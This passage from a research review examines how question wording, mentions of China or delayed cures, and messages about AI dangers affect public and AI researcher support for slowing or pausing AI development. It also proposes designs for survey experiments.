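People may also doubt that they would share in the growth. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), a report on US polling by Public First, found that Americans most widely recognised faster scientific progress and higher productivity as benefits of AI. Only 7% thought that AI was likely to raise workers' wages. Someone who expects the gains to go to other people gives up little by accepting slower growth. Delayed medical treatments might therefore matter more to respondents than lost income, since many already believe that AI will help science and anyone can fall ill.

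### Falling behind China

Pollsters have asked much more often about losing ground to China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters from December 2025. About 8 in 10 favoured a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States, and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the following month's Fox News poll, 59% said AI use was increasing too quickly. The samples differed, but the comparison suggests that perhaps a fifth of voters want care without thinking AI is moving too fast, so it would be wrong to count all 8 in 10 as wanting a slowdown.

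AIPI got a similar result in June 2024. According to TIME, 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" over moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful approach in this question meant stopping the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so respondents worried about China also had a reason to choose it.

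Another question in the same AIPI survey removed the risk of China winning the race by offering an option in which no country builds a powerful AI system. Given this choice, 50% favoured using the American lead to stop any country from building one, through safety restrictions and testing requirements, and 23% favoured building one as fast as possible to outpace China. Respondents did not have to consider whether the United States could stop other countries.

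Change Research, a US polling company, stated the tradeoff more clearly in an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* that a majority preferred stricter rules for AI even if the United States might lose its lead to China as a result. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even with that risk stated. Swartz gives no percentages for this choice, so the majority could be narrow. In March 2025, the company had found a majority for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Most voters in that earlier survey also wanted to keep the American lead and to slow China's AI development, so they did care about what they might give up.

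Dupont and colleagues found the opposite in May 2024. In their poll, 43% wanted the United States to prioritise staying at the technological frontier, while 35% wanted it to prioritise responsible development even if countries like China took the lead. They call this a forced choice, although 22% chose neither. Their report has a foreword by the director of the Center for Data Innovation, who argues that the United States must stay at the frontier. Polls that don't favour slowing can therefore also have sponsors and authors with a point of view.

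The table shows what each question linked to caution and to speed. A dash means the source does not give the share. The results for America's New Majority Project, a US polling organisation, are the answers voters gave after questions about China.

| Source and date | Attached to care | Attached to speed | For care | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, January 2024 | Avoiding safety risks and disruption to livelihoods | Better lives and richer economies | 47% | 24% |
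| Dupont and colleagues, May 2024 | China or others may take the lead | Staying at the frontier | 35% | 43% |
| TIME, June 2024 | Keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and adversaries | Being first to get extremely powerful AI | 75% in each party | – |
| America's New Majority Project, June 2024 | Limits on development | Developing AI as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |
| Axios, 2025 | Getting AI right, but later breakthroughs | Earlier breakthroughs, but mistakes | 77% | 23% |
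| Balara, December 2025 | Managing potential risks | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Swartz, April 2026 | Stricter rules, but perhaps losing the lead to China | Keeping the lead | Majority | – |

How a question presents competition with China may matter as much as whether it mentions China. Fox News presented staying ahead as a benefit of moving fast, and gave a benefit but no drawback for being careful. Dupont and colleagues presented losing the lead as a drawback of being careful, and gave no drawback for moving fast. The two descriptions state nearly the same fact. Baron and Ritov explain part of omission bias by loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Loss aversion would also lead us to expect "China takes the lead" to influence people more than "we stay ahead".

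Change Research's result fits this explanation poorly, because its question also linked caution to losing the lead, and a majority still supported stricter rules. Opinion may have changed in the two years between the polls. Voters may also prefer "stricter rules" for AI companies to the blander "responsible development", or may have noticed that the question described losing the lead only as a possibility. A split-sample experiment could settle which of these matters, but none of these pollsters reports having run one.

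Who supports slowing down may also depend on which downside the question mentions. In the Axios Harris poll, where the downside was later breakthroughs, 91% of baby boomers favoured going slowly, the most of any generation, compared with 74% of Generation Z. In the Fox News poll, where the alternative was staying ahead of China, voters under 30 were more likely to favour care than those aged 65 and over, although majorities of both did. America's New Majority Project found that only 23% of Generation Z thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk to Americans' safety than rapid development at home, compared with 43% of all voters. Older Americans seem to be patient about new technology but worried about China. If so, we cannot infer from a poll that mentions one downside how the same groups would respond to another.

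### Asking the same people twice

America's New Majority Project is the only one of these pollsters to report how much support changed after it mentioned a cost of slowing down. It first asked voters whether they preferred policies limiting rapid AI development in the United States or policies allowing it. It then asked about the risk of China becoming the world leader in AI, and apparently also whether voters trusted China's Communist Party to keep to an international agreement limiting AI (74% did not). Finally, it repeated the original question.

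| | Before the questions about China | After them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer limits on AI development | 66% | 50% | −16 points |
| Prefer the fastest development | 19% | 33% | +14 points |
| Neither | 15% | 17% | +2 points |

The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17, a far bigger change than YouGov found in its randomised test of April 2023, where mentioning critics of a pause made almost no difference. The drop is some of the best evidence that stating a cost can reduce support for restraint, but there are several reasons to think that 14 points overstates the effect of mentioning China.

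When a pollster repeats a question after giving people something to think about, respondents can easily guess that some of them are expected to change their answer, and some will do so for that reason. People who hear about China in a news report get no such hint. The questions in between also presented only one side, with nothing on how limits might make Americans safer or whether faster development would in fact keep China behind. Respondents gave their second answer within minutes, while China was still on their minds, and nobody knows how many would have given the same answer a week later.

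The opposite effect is also possible, because some people like to appear consistent and may have kept their first answer even though the argument about China had persuaded them. The before-and-after figures can't show which effect was stronger, because everyone who answered the question twice had also answered the questions about China.

Random assignment would avoid the problem. Half the sample would answer the question on limits first, and the other half would answer it only after the questions about China. Nobody would answer it twice, so nobody would have an earlier answer to defend or a hint that they should revise it. A third group, asked first about an unrelated foreign policy matter, would show whether China's progress in AI moved people or whether any mention of foreign rivals would have the same effect.

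Even if we take the 14-point shift at face value, limits still led by 50% to 33%. The argument about China reduced support for limits from two-thirds to half, which would matter a great deal in a close vote, but it did not make rapid development popular. After the questions, support for the fastest development was highest among Asian voters, at 41%, and they had moved by only 8 points.

### An experiment on delayed cures

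No published experiment appears to have randomly varied whether people read that slowing AI would delay cures, which diseases those cures would treat, or how many people would die because of the delay. YouGov's test came closest because critics in one version warned of losing enormous benefits, but it did not mention any specific disease or any deaths.

A suitable experiment would vary both whether the halt comes about through action or inaction and whether the question mentions cures. Respondents could be asked to imagine that companies train the most powerful AI systems under government licences that are about to run out. All would read that some researchers fear such systems could escape human control. Half would then read that the government proposes to revoke the licences and issue no more for two years, and the other half that it proposes to let them run out and issue no more for two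 years. Training is under way in both versions and stops for the same time, so any difference in support should come from omission bias rather than attachment to the status quo.

Half of each group, chosen at random, would also read that the halt is expected to delay new cancer treatments and that some patients would die waiting for them, which gives four versions of the question. If people only weigh lives against lives, mentioning the patients should reduce support by about the same amount whether the government revokes the licences or lets them run out. If people show omission bias, support should drop more when the government revokes them, because the deaths then follow from something it did.

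As in the test of the word "ban", an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference requires about 1,500 people on each side of a comparison, so about 3,000 people would be enough to measure the average effect of mentioning cures. The same 3,000 could also show the average effect of revoking the licences instead of letting them run out, because each comparison uses the whole sample.

Testing whether the drop is larger in one case than in the other takes many more. Suppose that mentioning cures reduces support from 60% to 50% when the government revokes the licences, but only from 60% to 55% when it lets them run out. The quantity of interest is the 5-point difference between the two drops. All four groups contribute chance variation to it, each with a p(1 − p) of about 0.24, so the number needed in each group is

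n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.24 / 0.05² ≈ 3,000

or about 12,000 people altogether. If weighting reduced the value of the sample by 30%, the pollster would need roughly 17,000. That is expensive, but smaller than the sample of more than 20,000 that YouGov used for its first question about a pause.

Status quo bias needs a separate test. The pollster could tell another group that a halt is already in force, ask whether it should continue for two more years, and compare their answers with those of people asked whether to start one. Both questions would have to state the same risks and delays.

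The pollster could also vary the number of deaths, telling one group that the delay would cause about 1,000 and another that it would cause about a million. If support were nearly the same in both groups, respondents would be reacting to the mention of dying patients rather than to their number. The pollster would also need to ask whether people believed the claim, since someone who doubts that AI will produce cancer treatments has no reason to count a delay in them as a harm. That question would have to come last, because asking it earlier would remind everyone of cures, including respondents whose version didn't mention them.

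## What happens when the question dwells on the dangers of AI

If mentioning the costs of slowing AI can reduce support for restraint, mentioning the dangers of AI might increase it. Many of the polls that find majority support for restraint mention a danger in the question or shortly before it. The sceptics' case would be much stronger if a few words about extinction or job losses were enough to persuade people to support a pause.

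### YouGov's check on its own questions

In YouGov's first poll of April 2023, 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. They had just answered the question about the open letter and its fears of "profound risks". Critics on social media and in the press suggested that the earlier questions had influenced the answers, so YouGov returned to the subject a few days later with several changes:

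- The question about a pause came after the ones about extinction instead of before them.
- Respondents considered eight other threats alongside AI, including nuclear weapons, climate change and an alien invasion.
- The 10% who thought AI could not possibly end humanity did not have to say how concerned they were about it.

Concern was 46% again, which is fairly good evidence that the letter's warning had not caused most of it. But the two polls were not a split-sample experiment, and YouGov changed several things between them. Letting people say that the threat was impossible could have lowered concern, while a series of questions about the end of humanity could have raised it by a similar amount. The second poll's margin of error of about 3 points could also hide a small effect.

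Support for a pause fell by 8 points between these polls among people who read the same wording, but concern about extinction did not change. Support for restraint can evidently change for reasons other than how worried people are.

In the second poll, naming a danger also seemed to make people more concerned. YouGov first asked about the end of the human race without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about specific causes, and 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. Anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also worry about humanity ending, so the figure for any single cause should be no higher than the general one. YouGov calls this result an example of the conjunction fallacy, the error of rating a specific event as more likely than a broader one that includes it.

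The gap is larger when we consider all the causes together. Only 17% were concerned about none of them, and the other 83% were concerned about at least one. At least 40% of the sample must therefore have expressed concern about a particular cause after expressing none about extinction in general. Zaller's account of survey answers would explain this, because naming a cause brings to mind a thought that the general question did not.

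The other threats on the list also help in interpreting the AI result. A quarter of respondents said they were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, though presumably few of them worried about it often. Concern about AI was much more common, at 46%, but some of those respondents had probably thought little about it until YouGov asked.

### Videos and articles about the dangers

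Several researchers have shown people a whole article or video about the dangers of AI, rather than just adding a sentence to a question. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of threats to humanity, showed news items to 300 US residents from Prolific, 50 per survey. The items included a CNN interview with Stuart Russell and a Time essay arguing that AI development should be shut down. Before and after seeing one, participants said whether AI labs should pause the training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months.

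On average, "yes" rose from 24% to 39%, "maybe" fell from 37% to 34%, and "no" fell from 39% to 27%. Support for a government moratorium, if the labs did not pause quickly, rose from 22% to 35%. The initial 24% is less than half of what YouGov and Rethink Priorities found in the same month. The "maybe" option probably accounts for much of the difference, since people with a mild leaning could choose it instead of "yes" or "no".

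The share saying "yes" fell after a Fox News item but reached 54% after the CNN and CNBC videos. A percentage based on 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 points, so these results don't establish that some outlets are more persuasive than others. The participants were also not typical Americans. A reader of the study's summary pointed out that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

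A rise of 15 points among 300 people is too large to be luck, but it's unclear how much of it the news items caused, because there was no control group that answered the same questions twice without seeing anything about AI in between. As with the poll that mentioned China, people who answer twice may guess what the researchers expect. Some may also have moved from "maybe" to "yes" because the first round of questions made them think. If "yes" had risen from 24% to 30% in a control group, the items would account for only 9 of the 15 points.

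Researchers ran a larger test with a control group in May 2024. About 3,000 Americans read a one-sentence definition of AI, and the control group read nothing else. A second group also read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. A third read an article of similar length on the harm AI could do in the same areas, such as surveillance and students who never learn to write. Everyone then rated their support for the further development of AI from 1 to 7.

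The article about harm lowered support by 0.67 points compared with the definition alone, and the article about benefits raised it by 0.24. Reading about harm also made people rate federal regulation as more important, but only by 0.21 points on a similar scale. It made them agree more, by 0.31 points, that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. Reading about benefits had no significant effect on either rating.

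The bad news therefore had almost three times as much effect on support for development as the good news. The exact figures are less certain because the researchers removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on their article, but couldn't screen the control group this way because it had no article. The remaining readers may have been more attentive, or more interested in AI, than the control group.

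Pollsters rarely put 400 words before a question. An earlier experiment used a single sentence, warning that AI brought many dangers and could mean the end of humanity. Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 59% of those who read a sentence about AI's benefits and 58% of those who read neither. These differences are about as small as those between YouGov's three introductions to the pause question, which suggests that a brief warning affects answers much less than an article does.

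### Fear, hope and a six-month pause

Johanna Roniger's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x risk* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation that, unlike those two experiments, asked about a pause. Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, all of which explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The first article covered only the dangers, the second emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Participants then read a short account of the opinions on both sides, which Roniger had modelled on Rethink Priorities' 2023 question, and said whether they would support a six-month pause on certain AI development.

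The frightening article increased support for a pause the most. People who reported feeling afraid while reading were more supportive of a pause, and people who reported feeling hopeful were less supportive. All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI above the control group's level. The differences between the articles were not significant, but average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, which Roniger attributes partly to their greater confidence that regulation would work.

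This is the most direct evidence that dwelling on danger increases support for a pause, and the effect appeared even though the question mentioned both sides. But Roniger's summary does not say how large the effect was. The groups, like those in YouGov's test of three introductions, were too small to reliably detect anything but large effects. There was only one article for each tone, so other differences between the articles could have caused the effect. Roniger also did not assign people to feel afraid or hopeful, and those who already wanted a pause may have been more likely to report fear. Roniger asks readers to treat the results with caution because the experiment tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

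No experiment published in 2026 appears to have measured support for a pause, slowdown or ban as its outcome. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences* (2026) randomly assigned people to different videos in June. Its plan lists an index of support for AI regulation among the main outcomes, but no separate measure of support for a pause.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues surveyed 815 Prolific users between January and May 2026, before and after they read several pages about AI. The questions covered topics such as loss of human control, the replacement of workers and the value of safety testing. The 97 people who read a "Doomsday" packet, which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons, changed their views substantially. The other 718 read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, and it made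 little or no difference whether these used human-like language (models that "think") or avoided it.

Rethink Priorities thought Monmouth University's description of AI as "computers that can think for themselves" might have frightened people. Hou and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that such language has a large effect on its own, though a phrase in the middle of a neutral article may be less striking than one in a poll question. Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found in an experiment with 862 people in Germany that machine-like descriptions of AI increased trust in it, as did an article about progress instead of risks.

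### Whether worry turns into support for policy

Messages about danger clearly affect what people think of AI. Their effects on what people want governments to do are smaller and less consistent.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They randomly assigned most of them to read a statement by a fictitious politician about automation and AI. An optimistic version predicted new jobs and higher productivity, and promised policies to promote the technology. A pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene on these technologies.

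The table gives the change in percentage points compared with the control group.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses when giving reasons | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

As with the mock news articles, bad news had more effect than good. The balanced statement, which gave both sides equal space, also increased demand for intervention. But the pessimistic statement did not make people more willing to sign a petition, even though one of the three offered called for protecting workers.

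Respondents could want politicians to "intervene" without wanting them to slow AI down. Some may have had tax credits for innovation in mind, and all three statements, including the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. Each statement also combined a prediction with a politician's promise to act on it, so the 6.7 points measure the effect of hearing about a danger and a remedy together. A poll question that mentions only the danger might have a smaller effect.

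Environmental messages show a similar gap between beliefs and policy. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), 2,142 US adults answered questions on scales from −100 to +100. Some first read that AI could greatly reduce the energy buildings use. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland, and a control group read neither.

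The message about electricity use lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points. It increased their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points, from a control group average of 42. The positive message raised expectations by 21 points and reduced support for regulation by 4, which chance could explain. Even the 5-point increase is less certain than it looks, because Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. In a standard two-sided test, the increase would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

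In that experiment, support for regulation moved less than a fifth as far as the belief that was supposed to drive it. One explanation is that regulating AI companies was already popular, so there were fewer people left to persuade. People may also want regulation for reasons unrelated to electricity, such as privacy or distrust of large companies, so learning about energy doesn't change their minds. Both explanations would apply to polls on slowing AI, where most people already lean towards restraint.

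Attributing the message to a scientist or to a news report made almost no difference to support for regulation. This is some evidence that citing technology leaders in a poll doesn't skew the results much, although a famous name might matter more than an unnamed scientist, and a politician's name certainly can.

### Extinction, jobs, children and electricity

Campaigners disagree about which dangers to emphasise, and the evidence they cite often measures something other than support for slowing AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with a threat unlike anything in their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead.

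In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst.

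Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18), so chance had little influence on its score. But a score shows only how a message compared with the other 17. A theme could rank last even if its messages made people eager to call their representative, or rank first even if they didn't. Participants did not report their support for a pause or any other policy, and there was no control group, so the test cannot show whether any message changed an opinion.

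With three messages per theme, a single message could also decide a theme's result. Mental health scored badly mainly because people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two as most compelling about as often as they picked them as least compelling. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth out of six among 18–24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, particularly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people do not reject every message about mass death.

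People can worry about a danger from AI without wanting a pause. Someone who worries about losing their job to AI might want retraining or higher unemployment benefits, and someone who worries about children might want age limits on chatbots. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, not a political matter. A person who believes that more powerful systems could kill everyone has a much more direct reason to stop companies from building them. Messages about extinction could therefore persuade fewer people that AI matters than messages about other dangers do, but increase support for a pause more among those they persuade.

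Roniger's results do not contradict the message test, because Roniger's three articles were all about catastrophe and differed in tone. To compare dangers fairly, researchers would have to randomly assign people to a control group or to one of four passages of equal length, about loss of control, job losses, harm to children or electricity use, and then ask everyone the same question about a pause. Detecting a 5-point difference between any two of the five groups would again take about 1,500 people in each, or 7,500 altogether.

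Another objection to extinction warnings is that they distract people from harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, except for a control group that saw none.

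The existential headlines increased the belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference of borderline statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for multiple tests. When they repeated this measure with 4,800 Americans, the rating was 0.11 points higher. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so this result is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in the second experiment.

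Participants in every group of the third experiment thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. A poll question about extinction may therefore add a worry without displacing the ones people find more plausible.

The order of the dangers could also matter. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups that heard about present-day harms before catastrophic ones. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and participants dismissed the future dangers as conjecture. Engagious then replaced these warnings with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants in the second round had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they found the catastrophic risks much easier to believe.

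Each round had different participants, and focus groups are too small and informal to measure an effect. Still, the contrast suggests that a real incident may raise support for restraint more than a famous person's prediction does, and pollsters could test this. Most of the questions about a pause have mentioned only predictions.

### Fading effects, opposing arguments and earlier exposure

Almost all of these experiments measured opinion within minutes of the message, but Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later. By then there was no detectable difference between the groups in demand for intervention or in support for any particular policy.

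This is good evidence that the effect shrank, but not that it disappeared. If each group lost the same share of respondents, the follow-up compared about 690 people who had read the pessimistic statement with about 870 who had read none, and the margin of error on the difference was close to 5 points. The follow-up would probably have detected an effect that was still 6.7 points, but would usually have missed one half that size. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government also happened between the surveys, and may have made people forget a short statement about automation.

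A framing effect that fades after ten minutes can still distort a poll, because respondents answer seconds after reading the question's introduction. The same effect is almost useless to a campaign that wants people to vote for a pause in November. An experiment that measures opinion immediately is therefore much better evidence about how polls work than about how public opinion changes.

In real debates, people who hear that AI could end humanity also hear that the warning is exaggerated. Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing effects were small when people saw competing frames, and several of the largest effects here came from one-sided messages. Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement still increased demand for intervention, by 4.0 points instead of 6.7, but it gave both sides equal space in a single politician's speech. In practice, one side may have more money, people may hear the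 warning weeks before the reply, and they may listen only to the side they already trust.

Many respondents have also encountered the message before the experiment begins. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on existential risk from AI, which included a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability that unimpeded development of advanced AI would lead to an existential catastrophe rose from 50% before the event to 70% after. Estimates moved less among people who were already more familiar with the subject. People who go to such a talk are hardly typical, and the survey had no control group, but it makes sense that an argument has less effect on someone who has heard it before.

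An experiment can seriously underestimate how much a message has changed opinion if many participants had already heard it. Suppose a warning about extinction raises support for a pause by 15 points among people who have never heard it and has no further effect on people who have. If 60% of the sample has already heard it, the experiment will find an effect of only 6 points. Those 60% will carry their earlier reaction into every group, including the control group, and into any poll whose question doesn't mention danger.

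## How policymakers and AI researchers answer, and whether wording moves them

Wording may affect the public's answers mainly because few people have thought much about AI policy. AI researchers know the subject, and politicians are used to judging proposals, so both groups might give steadier answers. But physicians given the disease problem reversed their choices when the wording changed, much as students did, which is a reason to doubt that expertise helps. AI researchers have also answered questions about AI with randomised wording, though most of these asked for forecasts rather than policy opinions.

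### Forecasts from AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). All had published in one of six leading AI conferences or journals the year before. They were asked, among other things, when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

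Some researchers, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for the chance of this to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (the fixed-probabilities version). Others estimated how likely it was within 10, 20 and 40 years (the fixed-years version). Someone who believes there is a 50% chance within 20 years can say so in either version, so comparing them tests equivalence framing. The fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point 17 years away, and the fixed-years group put it 34 years away.

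Part of that gap may come from the calculation. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers. If a researcher gave chances of 10%, 20% and 40% for the three dates, the year for a 50% chance was an estimate from that curve. But the fixed-years version also produced later forecasts in their 2016 and 2022 surveys. They do not know which version is more accurate and gave the two equal weight, which produced the widely quoted forecast of 2047.

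Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between the same two formats in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*. In May 2024, they used both to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when an AI system would be able to feel and perceive the world from its own point of view.

A larger gap in the 2023 survey is harder to interpret. Researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better than people by 2047, but the equivalent date for machines being able to take over every *occupation* was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive at about the same time as the first or earlier. But the occupations question followed others about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.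 Those differences could explain some of the 69-year gap.

### Three questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues also randomly assigned each researcher one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
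| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of an AI system is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so answers to the second question should be no higher than answers to the first, but the median was twice as high. The means differ by 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 5.5, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. YouGov found the same pattern when Americans expressed more concern about extinction from particular causes than about extinction in general. The evidence from the researchers is stronger because the groups were random and answered at the same time.

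Adding "within the next 100 years" should lower the probability. The mean was 1.8 points lower with that wording, but that difference could easily be chance. Judging by the medians, many researchers seem to have given a round number to express "small but worth worrying about" instead of calculating a probability for the exact event described.

### Whether researchers want AI slowed

The survey's question about pace had only one wording. It asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic about humanity's future. Of them, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 38% a faster one. Only 5% chose "much slower", the option closest to a pause.

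The closest match among the public polls is Verasight's seven-point scale, on which 47% leaned towards slowing AI. Support for slowing appears to be around 12 points lower among researchers, although the questions differed in other ways.

Researchers in the 2023 survey were also told to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. This removed a common objection to slowing down, that rivals would get ahead. Without that assumption, support for slowing down might have been even lower.

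One randomised change did concern a policy preference. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of the respondents an extra example of such research, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models. The two groups answered almost identically, and with 1,329 respondents the test would probably have detected a difference of more than about 0.15 standard deviations. Overall, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Researchers' preferences may be steadier than their forecasts, but adding a fifth example to a list of four is a very small change in wording.

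### Criticism of the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several researchers' objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He complained that many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and that some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity.

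Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, told the magazine that it was important to know whether most AI researchers thought existential risk was a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She replied more fully in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. She wrote that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so AI Impacts had little reason to please any particular funder, and that much of the money went to paying respondents. She added that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left in protest. Half of the respondents, she noted, considered everyday risks such as misinformation before the survey mentioned extinction.

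The reply's most persuasive point is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction or something similar. The figure therefore did not come from researchers already worried about extinction answering the survey in greater numbers.

This is a better response to the criticism that the wrong people took part than to the criticism about framing. Every version of the question named extinction, so comparing the versions cannot show how naming it affected the answers. People with no prior view might be especially likely to choose a figure like 5% when a question mentions a frightening possibility. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending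 on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events. Grace and colleagues think researchers' training might reduce this effect, but their survey did not test that.

### Later surveys of experts

AI Impacts has since repeated the survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 results and sums up researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

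For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about how to govern it. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies were.

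In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked experts, the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) the same questions, including when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Knowledge of the field affects how fast people expect AI to improve, which could lead experts and the public to different views on slowing it even if they had the same values.

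### One experiment on researchers and the public

In an experiment within Dreksler and colleagues' survey, researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years in the future and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. A random third read that safeguards were in place to make painful experiences less likely, another third read that there were none, and the rest read nothing about safeguards. Participants rated their support for the project from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support).

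| Information about safeguards | Researchers' mean | Public's mean | Researchers in support | Public in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 0.52 | 0.04 | 54% | 42% |
| No safeguards in place | −0.60 | −0.70 | 22% | 21% |
| Safeguards in place | 0.54 | 0.25 | 56% | 48% |

Researchers were more supportive than the public on average, but no less responsive to the question. Learning that there were no safeguards lowered their rating by 1.12 points, compared with 0.74 among the public. That difference is only just larger than chance could easily produce, so it is weak evidence that researchers reacted more strongly than the public, but the results are good evidence that their reaction was more than slight.

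Researchers gave almost the same ratings when told that safeguards were in place as when told nothing about them. Many of them may have assumed that a company would have safeguards unless they were told otherwise. The public's rating was 0.21 points higher with safeguards than with no information. This difference could be due to chance, or the public may have been less likely to make that assumption.

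Researchers would appear much more favourable to the project than the public in a poll that used only the version without any information, but the two groups would show almost no disagreement in a poll that used only the version without safeguards. The apparent gap between them can therefore depend on what a question leaves out.

Neither group was inconsistent, since a project without safeguards differs from one with them. The experiment also concerned harm to an AI system, not danger to people, and participants did not have to choose between continuing and pausing AI development.

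Other questions in the survey came closer to the choice between regulating and banning. Among the public, 66% agreed with immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience, while 31% supported a government ban and 41% opposed one. Among researchers, 41% agreed with immediate regulation and 40% disagreed, while 66% opposed a ban. Researchers were less favourable to both measures, but both groups supported regulation more than a ban, which fits the third reading of the polls.

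### Elected officials

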